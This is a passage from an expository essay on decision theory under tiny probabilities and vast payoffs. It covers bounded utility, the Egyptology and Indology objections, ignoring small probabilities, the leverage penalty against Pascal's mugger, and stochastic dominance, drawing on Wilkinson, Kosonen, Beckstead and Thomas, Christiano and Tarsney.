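The model has tails of this kind only if clusters reproduce exactly as fast as they die out. If they die out faster, one cluster leads on average to 1/(death rate − birth rate) cluster-years, which is finite. If they reproduce faster, life may last forever, and Wilkinson sets infinite outcomes aside. An exact match would be a remarkable coincidence, but the average is also infinite if the agent instead spreads its credence evenly over possible differences between the rates, down to zero.

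Known physics also seems to rule out endless growth. Wilkinson replies that any nonzero probability of endless growth is enough, just as a small doubt about physics was enough to bring payoffs of 3^^^3 back into consideration.

If he is right, an agent that uses expected value alone can't say that saving a child is better than doing nothing. It can't even say that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good.

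### Extending expected value

Wilkinson tests several ways of extending expected value to such cases.

- **Weak expectation** uses the average result of many independent runs, if this settles down. For the Aquila game it never does.
- **Relative expectation** compares two options by matching their outcomes rank by rank, the median of one with the median of the other and so on, and averaging the differences.
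- **Invariant value** ignores the best and worst outcomes at first, cutting the same small probability ε from each end. It takes the expected value of what remains and sees what this approaches as ε shrinks to zero.

Wilkinson favours a combination of the last two, which matches outcomes by rank and cuts both ends of the comparison equally.

| What the agent can change | Expected value or weak expectation | Relative expectation | Wilkinson's combination |
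|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No answer | Equally good | Equally good |
| Save one life now | No answer | Saving is better | Saving is better |
| Make a good future likelier if life survives | No answer | Change is better | Change is better |
| Make survival likelier | No answer | No answer | Depends on whether the future leans good or bad |
| Several of these at once | No answer | No answer | An answer in each case |

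An agent that follows this combination may violate one of the standard axioms of expected utility, by preferring A to B but not preferring a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. The equal cuts may also look arbitrary. They give the Aquila game a value of 0, but cutting twice as much probability from the top as from the bottom would send its value towards minus infinity. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts always give a symmetric gamble a value equal to its midpoint, which seems a good reason to use them for anyone who already finds expected value plausible.

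The extension also makes the agent more willing to take long shots. If the future leans towards good outcomes, any increase in the chance of survival is better than any finite number of lives saved now. V is then infinite in the model of the budget split, so an agent with constant returns on ordinary goods spends everything on the long shot if its money raises the chance of success at all. If the future leans towards bad outcomes, increasing the chance of survival is worse than any finite loss. The agent's choice therefore depends on which way the future leans, and it may have hardly any evidence about that.

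Wilkinson considers avoiding this with a utility function that flattens out for very good and very bad outcomes. His example, the square root, is not quite flat enough to give the Aquila game an expected utility, but the cube root and the logarithm are. Both are unbounded, however, so some distributions with more extreme payoffs would still have no expected utility.

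## Putting a ceiling on value

If utility has both a ceiling and a floor, the agent can always rank its options by expected utility. A ceiling also rules out the first premise of the argument for long shots. If no outcome is worth more than M, a probability p of any prize is worth at most p × M, so the agent keeps a sure good worth v whenever p is below v/M.

Suppose an agent gives n good lives a utility of

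u(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰)

The first lives count almost equally, 10¹⁰ lives are worth half the maximum utility of 1, and no number of lives reaches that maximum. A sure 10⁹ lives has a utility of about 0.091, so the agent will keep them rather than take a 9% chance of any larger number, even 3^^^3.

Kosonen explains that a ceiling also follows from continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, continuity requires that some small enough chance of X, with Z otherwise, is worse than Y. Without a ceiling, X could be a St Petersburg game. Any chance of playing that game has infinite expected utility, so no chance is small enough. An agent without a ceiling can keep the axiom only if it leaves such games out of the gambles it ranks, as Garrabrant proposes.

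### Height and shape

A ceiling protects ordinary goods only if it is below the break-even value or not far above it, and there is no general reason why it should be. Wilkinson objects that any ceiling makes an agent's choices depend on the scale of the problem. Offered one life for certain or a 90% chance of two, the agent above takes the gamble. If both payoffs are 10¹¹ times larger, it takes the sure 10¹¹ lives, because their value of 0.909 is more than the gamble's expected value of 0.9 × 0.952. Wilkinson holds that each extra life adds as much value as the last, so multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change the ranking. Anyone who wants a ceiling has to deny this, and should also be able to explain why the curve bends at around 10¹⁰ lives rather than 10²⁰.

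The next choice is how quickly utility approaches the ceiling. The function above approaches it slowly and is still about 1% below it at 10¹² lives, so an agent certain of 10¹² lives would accept almost a 1% risk of losing them all for a large enough increase. An exponential function, u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/10¹⁰), is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ below the ceiling at the same point, so an agent using it would accept practically no risk.

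Such an agent can make strange choices even at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the agent chooses the first toss, giving up the chance of a far longer life to avoid the chance of one more second of misery. A floor on value leads to similarly strange choices about bad outcomes. Kosonen points out that an agent near its floor might accept an even chance of many more miserable lives for an even chance that one more person gets a lollipop.

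The slow function has the same problem at larger numbers. Beckstead and Thomas describe a mechanism with a 10% chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. A new design saves 10,000, except that one activation in a hundred goes wrong and saves only 999. Each later design multiplies the usual number by ten and saves one fewer life when the activation goes wrong. Every redesign looks like a clear improvement, but an agent with u(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰) rejects the next one when the mechanism usually saves 10²² lives. It turns down a 9.9% chance of saving 9 × 10²² more people because of a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

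### What the ceiling applies to

An agent could limit how much value a single life can contain. It would then refuse some of the devil's deathbed trades, which offer one person ever more years. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical that extra happy years have limited value, but they find such a limit more plausible than one on other goods. The limit makes no difference to Dyson's Wager, where the prize is a vast number of separate lives. Similarly, if the agent limits the value of each civilisation but not their number, it can still be reckless about founding civilisations.

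A single ceiling on the value of everything that exists closes these gaps, but Christiano prefers to limit how much the size of a universe matters. He thinks that within one universe, twice as much flourishing is close to twice as good, but a universe twice as large is not twice as important. Given two equally simple universes of sizes 10²⁰ and 10³⁰, he might care twice as much about what happens in the larger one, or only 1.000001 times as much, but not 10¹⁰ times as much. He accepts that each life in the larger universe then matters less to him, which Soares found counterintuitive.

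One precise way to cap value is to give every possible universe a fixed weight, or measure, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent scores what happens in each universe from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by the universe's weight and adds the results. The total cannot exceed 1, no matter how many universes there are or how large they are. The weights might depend on how simple each universe is to describe, as prior probabilities do in Solomonoff induction.

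Suppose an agent scores a universe by the fraction of its room that good lives fill. The agent gives a weight of 0.999 to a universe with room for 10²⁰ lives and a weight of 0.001 to one with room for 3^^^3. Raising the small universe's score by one part in a million is worth about 10⁻⁶, while raising the large one's by ten parts in a million is worth 10⁻⁸. The agent therefore works on the small universe, even though it could add unimaginably more lives in the large one.

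Christiano argues for a view of this kind by asking what matters most for the long-term future. He sees at least a 5% chance that a civilisation could compute almost without using up its energy supply, which might allow 10¹⁰⁰ times as many lives as he would otherwise expect. He sees perhaps a 1% chance that resources gathered early bring exponential returns, which would make rapid expansion urgent, and perhaps a 20% chance that the universe is vast but mostly out of our reach, in which case avoiding extinction would matter more than speed. If value rises in proportion to the number of lives, the answer depends on the largest possibility one imagines, and one can always imagine a larger one. If size hardly matters, each possibility counts roughly according to its probability.

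Soares was not persuaded, because he thought that regions nobody can affect should make no difference to the choice and that errors in computation would limit the largest estimates. Scoring universes by the share filled also leads to odd choices when an agent can change a universe's size. The agent would prefer a full universe of 10²⁰ lives to a larger one that was 40% full with 4 × 10²⁹ lives.

### How lives beyond reach change the choice

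The main drawback of putting a ceiling on the total value of everything that exists is that an agent's choices can depend on lives it cannot affect. Suppose the agent with u(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰) must choose between creating 10⁹ good lives for certain and a 1% chance of creating 10¹². If nobody else exists, the sure option is worth 0.091 and the gamble 0.0099, so the agent chooses the sure option. Now suppose that 10¹³ people are already living good lives in a galaxy the agent cannot reach. The agent is then so close to its ceiling that either option adds very little, but the gamble adds about nine times as much as the sure option, so the agent chooses the gamble.

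| Good lives beyond reach | Utility added by a sure 10⁹ lives | Utility added by a 1% chance of 10¹² lives | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | Sure lives |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.024 | 0.0049 | Sure lives |
| 10¹¹ | 0.00082 | 0.00082 | Either |
| 10¹² | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | Gamble |
| 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | Gamble |

Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. Jefferson McMahan and Derek Parfit used it against the view that we should maximise average well-being. On that view, whether to have a child depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because their well-being affects whether an extra life would raise or lower the average of all lives ever lived. Wilkinson extends the objection to choices between gambles. He proposes Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two gambles should never change which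 is better. The agent in the table violates this principle.

Beckstead and Thomas show how extreme the violations can be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a distant galaxy contains 10²³ good lives, and an agent must choose between two projects. The first creates 10³⁵ lives here if that galaxy is inhabited. The second creates 10²³ lives here in one particular situation, with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹³, in which the galaxy is empty. The first project would create a trillion times as many lives and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. But if the galaxy is inhabited, the agent is already within 10⁻¹³ of its ceiling, so it values the second project ten times as highly. Their argument applies to any timid theory, whether or not it uses a ceiling.

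### A function that ignores the background

The exponential function avoids part of this problem. With u(n) = 1 − e^(−n/N) and b good lives in the background, creating n more adds

u(b + n) − u(b) = e^(−b/N) × (1 − e^(−n/N))

The background b multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, e^(−b/N), so it never changes their order. With N = 10¹⁰, the agent prefers the sure 10⁹ lives to the 1% chance of 10¹² whether there are no other people or 10¹³. If the agent doesn't know b, the factor is replaced by its average, and the order stays the same as long as that average is finite and b is independent of how the gambles turn out.

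The exponential function prevents recklessness about good outcomes, but it has no floor, so it makes the agent much more reckless about bad ones. If n counts bad lives as negative, utility falls faster and faster as things get worse. With N = 10¹⁰, the agent would accept 10¹⁰ bad lives for certain to avoid a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 2.4 × 10¹² bad lives, which is only 240 times as many. An agent that simply added up lives would do this only if the possible harm exceeded 10¹¹⁰ bad lives.

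Adding a floor brings back the dependence on the background. Background Independence requires a background to multiply all differences in utility by the same factor. Among smooth, increasing utility functions, only straight lines and exponential curves have this property, and none of them has both a ceiling and a floor.

### The Indology objection

Another of Wilkinson's arguments concerns agents that reject recklessness but accept Background Independence. Suppose such an agent prefers one life for certain to a one in a million chance of any number of lives. It is also unsure how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation. Neither option changes that past, but the agent cares about total value, which includes it.

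If the agent includes the unknown past in the total and is uncertain enough about it, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure life, because it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every possible total. The sure life hardly changes the chance of reaching any particular total, while a vast enough prize can add almost one in a million to it. Wilkinson uses a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has much thicker tails. In this example its scale, the distance from the centre within which half the probability lies, must be at least a million lives.

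The agent should therefore choose the gamble. But if it spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly how much good there had been, it would choose the sure life, whatever the amount. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational, because the agent already knows that it would choose the sure life after studying, and still has to choose the gamble now.

An expected utility maximiser whose utility has a ceiling and a floor avoids the Indology objection. Its expected utility is an average over the possible pasts, so if it prefers the gamble now, there is at least one possible past that would leave this preference unchanged if the agent learned it had happened. It avoids the objection only because it violates Background Independence, which exposes it to the Egyptology objection. An agent with the exponential function satisfies Background Independence, but its utility has no floor, so with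 a Cauchy distribution, the possibility of a terrible past gives both options an expected utility of minus infinity.

### Whether these arguments support recklessness

Russell thinks these arguments support recklessness less than they seem to, and Kosonen sets out his reasons. One concerns separability, the natural general version of the idea that an agent should ignore whatever is the same far away. Separability also applies when the agent is uncertain what is happening there. Russell describes two St Petersburg games, one near and one far away, whose prizes are happy lives. Separability implies that replacing both with slightly better games is an improvement. But he sets up the games so that the total number of lives has the same probabilities before and after, so by stochastic dominance nothing has improved. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore let distant events matter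 in some cases.

His other result concerns the Indology objection. Wilkinson's argument relies on the principle that if one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, then it is not better before the answer is known. Reckless agents violate this principle too, as Lin did when she was willing to pay to swap her St Petersburg ticket after seeing any result, but not before. So if recklessness is true, at least one premise of the argument for it is false.

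Russell's results seem to show that the Indology objection gives little reason to prefer recklessness to a ceiling. The Egyptology objection keeps some force because his games have infinitely many possible prizes. In the simple case where an agent knows how many people live elsewhere, it ignores them if it values lives in proportion to their number, but not if it puts a ceiling and a floor on value.

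### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen proves a different problem for an agent that judges a world by its total well-being but converts this total into a utility with a ceiling. Such an agent will sometimes prefer an option that is, ex ante, worse for someone and better for no one.

For example, suppose a total well-being of w has a utility of w/(w + 1), and the same function, applied to Alice's well-being alone, measures how good a gamble is for her. Alice has a well-being of 1. A coin toss would raise it to 3 on heads and lower it to 0.5 on tails. Accepting the toss has an expected value of 0.54 for her, compared with 0.50 for declining, so she should accept.

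Suppose there is also a large group of people whom Alice's choice does not affect. If the coin lands heads, they have good lives with a total well-being of 99, and if it lands tails, they have neutral lives with a total of 0. Alice's gain on heads raises the world's utility only from 0.9901 to 0.9903, while her loss on tails lowers it from 0.50 to 0.33. The agent therefore wants Alice to decline, although accepting is better for her and makes no difference to anyone else.

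Using a different utility function does not help. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of adding or removing a fixed amount of Alice's well-being. If the agent liked the gamble at least as much as declining it, whatever the total well-being of everyone else, each additional amount would have to add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility would have no ceiling. If the agent always liked declining at least as much, each further loss would have to subtract at least as much utility as the one before, so utility would have no floor. If utility has both a ceiling and a floor, the agent's preference must therefore change with the total, even though whether the gamble is good for Alice does not depend on the total. The proof does not apply to the exponential function, which has no floor, but that function still gives the wrong answer in the example, where the other people's lives depend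 on the same coin.

The result is especially awkward for utilitarians, who often defend their view by appealing to the principle that what is better for everyone must be better overall. Kosonen notes that the result could be taken to support average utilitarianism, which needs no such conversion if each person's own utility has limits. But average utilitarianism is the original target of the Egyptology objection. Kosonen prefers ignoring small probabilities to imposing a ceiling, but she does not treat the result as decisive in favour of that approach, because it also violates the principle.

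### Reasons to let remote facts matter

A choice can reasonably depend on distant facts. For example, how much effort to spend on saving a manuscript from a fire depends on whether another copy exists, even on the other side of the world. Soares was open to the idea that once a universe is large enough to contain every reasonably distinct kind of flourishing civilisation, more space adds little value. An agent that values variety like this has good reason to care about what exists elsewhere. But Soares was torn about whether a second identical copy of some happy people is nearly worthless or as good as the first, and Christiano does not find it appealing to count only distinct experiences.

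This reply works better for variety than for helping people in need. Beckstead and Thomas say that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty has more than trivial value, even if many wonderful things once happened in remote galaxies. The agent can answer that it still prefers helping them to doing nothing. But in an infinite universe full of good lives, value would already be at the agent's ceiling, so helping them would add nothing.

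Another reply is to count only what the agent can affect. The agent in the table would then ignore the distant galaxy and choose the sure 10⁹ lives every time. Beckstead and Thomas refer to objections that others have raised against such rules. These rules can also make an agent inconsistent over time.

### Why long shots remain

Even an agent with a fairly low ceiling will accept some long shots. With u(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰), a 1 in 10¹² chance of an unlimited number of lives is worth about a hundredth of a life. Kosonen notes that an agent with a ceiling would therefore pay Pascal's mugger something, but not everything it has, unless perhaps the mugger kept coming back.

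A large background of existing good lives can make the agent accept far worse odds. When a prize is small compared with this background, the curve is almost straight over the relevant range, so the agent chooses almost as if it were counting lives. If it believed that there were 10¹⁰⁰ good lives elsewhere, it would give up a sure 10⁹ lives for a 1 in 10⁸⁰ chance of 10⁹⁹. The same ceiling would no longer prevent this choice.

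A small doubt about the background can reverse the choice. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that 10¹³ good lives exist elsewhere and sees a 0.1% chance that none do. Adding 10⁹ lives is worth almost a million times as much if there are no others, so that 0.1% chance accounts for nearly all of the option's expected utility. The agent therefore chooses the sure lives, as if it believed nobody else existed.

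Fixed weights on universes do not rule out long shots either. They stop an agent from devoting everything to a huge universe that probably does not exist. But if value within a universe is proportional to the share of its capacity that is filled, an agent that knows its universe has room for 3 × 10⁹³ lives will still accept Dyson's Wager at odds of 1 in 10⁵⁰.

### Keeping the ceiling in place

An agent that fixes its ceiling in advance keeps to its plans under the conditions given earlier for any fixed utility function. If it also has a floor, every plan has a finite expected utility, which meets one of those conditions. The two bounds also protect the agent from McGee's endless series of bets. For example, an agent might plan to take the gamble if a telescope finds 10¹³ people elsewhere, and otherwise to choose the sure 10⁹ lives. If the telescope finds them, it takes the gamble as planned.

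An agent that gives universes fixed weights can also be consistent, even though it scores each possible universe relative to that universe's size, because it uses the same scale before and after it learns which universe it is in. The agent that rescaled its utilities failed to follow its plans because it switched to a new scale after learning the size of the universe.

Counting only future lives is a less safe way to answer the Egyptology objection, because the agent's preferences can then reverse over time. Suppose 10¹² good lives will exist over the next century whatever the agent does. After that, the agent will choose between a sure 10⁹ further lives and a 1% chance of 10¹². Today, all the lives are in the future, so an agent with u(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰) counts them all and plans to take the gamble. A century later, it no longer counts the first 10¹² and prefers the sure 10⁹.

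To keep to its plan, this agent must keep counting lives after they end, including those in ancient Egypt if it counted them at the start. An agent with the exponential function can ignore the past without changing its choices, but that function sets no lower limit on value.

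## Discounting small probabilities or revising them

An agent that won't put an upper limit on value can still try to avoid long shots by ignoring very small probabilities, arguing that they are even smaller than they seem, or replacing expected utility with a weaker rule that doesn't require taking long shots.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that very small probabilities should count as zero, and the idea still has defenders. Smith advocates a version in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) as a solution to the Pasadena game and its relatives. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended another in 2019 and named the view Nicolausian discounting. The agent picks a threshold, such as 1 in 100,000, ignores every outcome less likely than that, and maximises expected utility over the rest. It therefore refuses Dyson's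 Wager at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, even if the prize is 3^^^3 lives.

A threshold gives less protection against the devil's deathbed trades. An agent that values each year equally accepts every trade that keeps its ticket's chance of working above the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, it accepts 11,507 trades and ends with about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living. With a threshold of 1 in 100, it would stop after 4,602 trades, with a 1% chance. A threshold high enough to leave it with good odds would also make it ignore many ordinary dangers.

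### A route with three steps

A threshold can also make an agent act against its own plan. Suppose a route to vast value has three steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Other people pay for the first two. The agent can pay for the third with its whole budget, which would otherwise buy 100 units of ordinary goods. Success is worth 10¹⁵ units, and the threshold is 1 in 100,000.

| Stage | Chance that the third step is reached | Chance that the whole route succeeds | What the agent wants to do at the third step |
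|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 in 10⁶, ignored | 1 in 10⁹, ignored | No preference |
| After one success | 1 in 1,000, counted | 1 in 10⁶, ignored | Keep its money |
| After two successes | Certain | 1 in 1,000, counted | Pay |

After one success, the agent counts the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100 units but ignores the 1 in a million chance of the prize, so it plans not to pay for the third step. After a second success, the third step has an expected value of 10¹² units, so the agent pays. Its values haven't changed, and it always knew that the third step would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding if the first two did.

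At the start, an expected utility maximiser would plan to pay for the third step if the first two succeeded, and would value that plan at about a million units. The agent with the threshold would accept a penny to give up its right to pay for that step.

After one success, the agent would also pay a trustee to lock its budget away so that it can't pay for the third step. Keeping its money at that step saves 100 units with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so it would give the trustee up to 0.1 units. If it pays 0.05 units, it ends up 0.05 units poorer, whatever happens, than if it had refused to pay for the third step without a trustee.

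The agent has violated Independence, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The axiom requires an agent that prefers X to Y to also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, if the outcomes are otherwise the same. Here X is paying for the last step and Y is keeping the money. The agent prefers X when it faces the choice directly, but not when it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of facing it.

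A threshold can violate the continuity axiom too. Suppose an agent ignores any chance below 1 in 100,000, and prefers a chance of exactly 1 in 100,000 of getting 10¹⁵ units to one unit for certain. If that chance falls at all, the agent ignores it and takes the single unit. Continuity requires the agent to keep its original preference when the reduction is small enough.

### Sticking to the plan

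*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that these two violations make an agent that ignores small probabilities vulnerable to money pumps. The agent might escape through resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and following it even when it later prefers something else. In the example, it would keep its money at the third step and would not need to pay a trustee.

A drawback of resoluteness is that what an agent should do depends on when it started planning. A resolute agent that made its plan after the first success must pass up a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10¹⁵ units to keep 100. A second agent with the same values and evidence, which first hears of the route after two successes, gives up the 100 units to try the last step. The earlier an agent started planning, the more it ignores, since most of the particular situations an adult faces were less likely than 1 in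 100,000 when judged from childhood.

Kosonen considers several ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that the money pump for Independence makes ignoring small probabilities less plausible. That seems right for an agent that will receive evidence in stages, as any agent pursuing a long shot will.

### How to group outcomes

An agent that uses a threshold also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. Suppose a raffle has a million tickets, each with a different prize. Every prize has a 1 in a million chance, so an agent with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten happy years. If those years count as a single outcome, the agent wants them. But the years could go in a huge number of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and an agent that lists these separately sees no value in the offer.

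Monton would break such ties by dominance, so that the agent at least chooses an option that is better in every case. Beckstead and Thomas reply that this doesn't help when one option is better in almost every case but not all.

One proposed repair is tail discounting. The agent orders an option's possible payoffs from worst to best and sets aside a small slice of probability, ε, at each end. It ranks options by the expected value of what remains, and uses the slices only to break ties. The agent in the raffle now counts nearly all the prizes, and it doesn't matter how finely anyone describes the happy years.

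Under this rule, a chance p of a single prize, with nothing otherwise, has a weight of

(p − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

for any p between ε and 1 − ε. With ε at 1 in 100,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance counts almost in full, and a chance of exactly 1 in 100,000 counts for nothing except to break ties. If the chance is 0.1% higher than that, its weight is about 10⁻⁸, so the agent gives up a sure good for any prize more than about 10⁸ times as valuable. A tiny change in the odds can therefore turn a prize the agent ignores into one it gives up everything for. Tail discounting also leads to the same reversal on the three-step route.

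Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, including tail discounting, either is as reckless as maximizing expected utility or produces cyclic preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context.

A cycle might arise if an agent compares options state by state and ignores any state whose probability is below the threshold. Suppose there are 200,000 equally likely states, and the agent starts with 1,000 units in each. Each trade adds 0.001 units in every state but removes the original 1,000 units from a different state. The agent accepts each trade because it ignores the state with the loss, which has a probability of only 1 in 200,000. After 200,000 trades, each of which it considered an improvement, the agent has 200 units in every state instead of 1,000, and it prefers what it had at the start.

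*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists further problems with excluding unlikely states. An agent that excludes them is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one. It also won't bet on an excluded state at any odds.

An agent that applies the threshold to outcomes faces a further problem when dividing a budget, because the value of a donation depends on the total chance of success as well as the chance the money adds. Suppose a pursuit worth 10¹⁵ units has a 1 in 50,000 chance of success, and a donation would raise that chance by 10⁻⁹. The existing chance is above the threshold of 1 in 100,000, so the agent counts the increase in full and values the donation at a million units. If the pursuit started with a 1 in 200,000 chance, the agent would value the same donation at nothing, because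 the total would still be below the threshold.

The agent could apply the threshold only to the chance that its own action adds. But suppose ten million donors could each raise the chance of success by 10⁻⁹, for a total of one percentage point. Each donor would ignore their own contribution, so nobody would give.

### The mugger's offer

The second repair keeps expected utility but revises the probabilities in cases like Pascal's mugging. In Kosonen's version, a stranger asks for a small amount of money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension.

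The stranger is promising 10¹⁸ happy days in exchange for the agent's money. If the money would otherwise buy one happy day, an agent that values each day equally should pay if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that the stranger is telling the truth. If the agent says the chance is only 1 in 10³⁰, the stranger can promise 10⁴⁰ days instead. A larger promise is less believable, but the agent's probability may not fall as fast as the promise grows.

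One reply is that paying the mugger is a poor choice even for a reckless agent. The same five dollars spent on bednets might save a child who grows up to discover how to reach other dimensions, and this is perhaps more likely than the mugger being honest. That is a good reason not to pay him, but the agent would then be buying bednets for the sake of people in other dimensions, and it would stop as soon as it found a slightly more likely way to reach them.

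### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall as fast as the promised payoff grows. If one person decides what happens to N people, only one of those N can be the person who decides. The agent should therefore think, before looking at any other evidence, that it has at most about a 1 in N chance of being that person. This reduction is called the leverage penalty.

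Suppose the agent gives a one in a billion chance to there being a world in which somebody's five dollars could save N lives. With the penalty, the chance that its own five dollars would do so is 10⁻⁹/N, and the expected number of lives saved is

N × 10⁻⁹/N = 10⁻⁹

for any N. The mugger gains nothing by promising more.

With enough evidence, the agent can still overcome the penalty and believe that it has a lot of influence. A penalty of 1 in 10¹⁰ takes about 33 bits of evidence to overcome, where each bit doubles the odds in favour of a hypothesis. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If the agent's choices could affect that many, it would need about 173 bits. Careful measurements and records could provide even that much evidence.

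Overcoming a penalty of 1 in 3^^^3, by contrast, would take a number of bits about as large as a tower of threes only one level shorter than 3^^^3 itself. By Sandberg and Manheim's figure, everything within reach can store about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits, which is less than a tower of five threes. A person takes in far less, perhaps 10¹² bits over several days.

Suppose the mugger opens a door in the air and takes the agent on a tour of the Seventh Dimension that lasts for days, and everything is as he described it. The agent must compare his story with other explanations, such as a hallucination, and even an absurd explanation can be more likely than his story. On one estimate, the chance that matter in empty space falls by accident into the exact form of a particular brain is 1 in e^(10⁶⁶). An accident that also produced exactly the agent's memories of the tour would be less likely by a further factor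 of about 2^(10¹²). This is still enormously more likely than 1 in 3^^^3, so the agent must think it more likely that it is an accidental brain with false memories than that the mugger is telling the truth.

Most people would believe the mugger after such a tour. If an agent expects that the tour would convince it, then by Bayes' rule its present probability for his story can't be anywhere near as low as 1 in 3^^^3. The agent has to give up either the full penalty on the story's probability or the idea that it could ever learn that the mugger was honest.

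The penalty also doesn't cover every vast payoff, because it depends on there being N people, any of whom might have been the one to decide. In the Lifespan Dilemma, the only person affected is the one deciding, so the argument gives no reason to doubt a promise of 3^^^3 years. It also gives an agent that values diamonds no reason to doubt a promise of 3^^^3 diamonds, since diamonds don't make decisions.

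### Christiano's objection

Christiano thinks the penalty may be a good reason to doubt that one decision has a gigantic effect, but that it doesn't address his concern, which is the value of whole universes. If one universe can contain 3^^^3 people whose lives depend on a single decision, another can contain 3^^^3 people in normal situations, each making similar decisions of their own. Nobody in the second universe has unusual influence, so the penalty doesn't apply to it.

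Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance that it lives in such a universe, where N others reason as it does. If it chooses a better lunch, it can expect them to do the same, so it values the choice at 10⁻⁵⁰ × N better lunches. The penalty removes the factor of N from the mugger's offer but not from the choice of lunch. If N is 3^^^3, choosing a better lunch has far more expected value than paying the mugger.

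This depends on counting similar decisions elsewhere as part of what the agent chooses, which not everyone accepts. An agent that counts them may still behave normally most of the time. When it chooses lunch, for example, multiplying the value of every option by N doesn't change which is best. But it will base its decisions on what would be best in the largest universes it can imagine. And if utility has no upper limit, its expected utilities may not exist.

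Soares agreed with Christiano about the sandwiches. He was not enthusiastic about artificially dividing a probability by 3^^^3, and hoped that a better account of how agents find themselves in the universe would give gambles with vast payoffs low probabilities without a special rule, but nobody in the exchange had such an account. For now, the penalty is a plausible answer to the mugger, but it doesn't show how an agent with unbounded utility should choose in general.

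### Rejecting only dominated options

The third repair replaces expected utility with a much weaker rule that forbids only stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

On its own, this rule allows too much. A 99% chance of saving 1,000 lives doesn't dominate saving one life for certain, because the second option is more likely to save at least one life. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that the rule requires much more of an agent that cares about the total value in the world and is very uncertain what that total will be.

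*Tiny probabilities of great value* shows how this can happen with an example, given here with smaller numbers. A distant planet has a 40% chance of being empty and a 20% chance each of having one, two or three happy inhabitants. An agent on Earth can either create one happy life for certain or take a gamble that creates four if the planet is empty and none otherwise.

| Total happy lives | Chance with the sure life | Chance with the gamble |
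|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 60% | 80% |
| At least 3 | 40% | 60% |
| At least 4 | 20% | 40% |

The gamble dominates if the agent counts everyone, but neither option dominates if it counts only lives on Earth. With a wider range of possible populations, the gamble can dominate at much longer odds. Suppose the planet is equally likely to have any number of inhabitants from 1 to 999,999, and slightly more likely to have none than to have any one of those numbers. Then a gamble with just over a 1 in a million chance of creating a million lives dominates the sure life.

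The essay uses its example to argue for recklessness, assuming that uncertainty about distant places shouldn't affect what we do here. Tarsney rejects that assumption and accepts that an agent's uncertainty about things it cannot affect may determine what the agent is rationally required to do.

### Why the extreme cases stay optional

In the example, the gamble pays exactly when the planet is empty, but background uncertainty can have the same effect even when it is independent of the gamble. The choice is between one life for certain and a chance p of V lives. For any total t, the sure life brings the total up to t when the background falls short of t by no more than one life. The gamble does so when it pays and the background falls short by no more than V lives. The gamble dominates if it is at least as likely as the sure life to close the gap for every t, and more likely for some t.

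Suppose the background follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially on both sides. Let b be its scale, the average distance from the middle. Low totals are the hardest test for the gamble, and it dominates when

p ≥ (1 − e^(−1/b)) / (1 − e^(−V/b))

If b is much larger than V, this is close to p ≥ 1/V, which is the condition for the gamble to have the higher expected value. If V is much larger than b, it is close to p ≥ 1/b, and increasing the prize makes no further difference. The table uses a scale of a million lives.

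| Prize in lives | Smallest chance at which expected value favours the gamble | Smallest chance at which dominance requires it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10⁶ | 1 in 10⁶ | about 1 in 630,000 |
| 10⁹ | 1 in 10⁹ | about 1 in 10⁶ |
| 3^^^3 | 1 in 3^^^3 | about 1 in 10⁶ |

Tarsney proves this pattern more generally. With enough background uncertainty, an option with the higher expected value dominates its rival, but this takes much more uncertainty when the advantage depends on a tiny chance of an extreme payoff. He thinks this fits most people's belief that taking long shots is permissible but not required.

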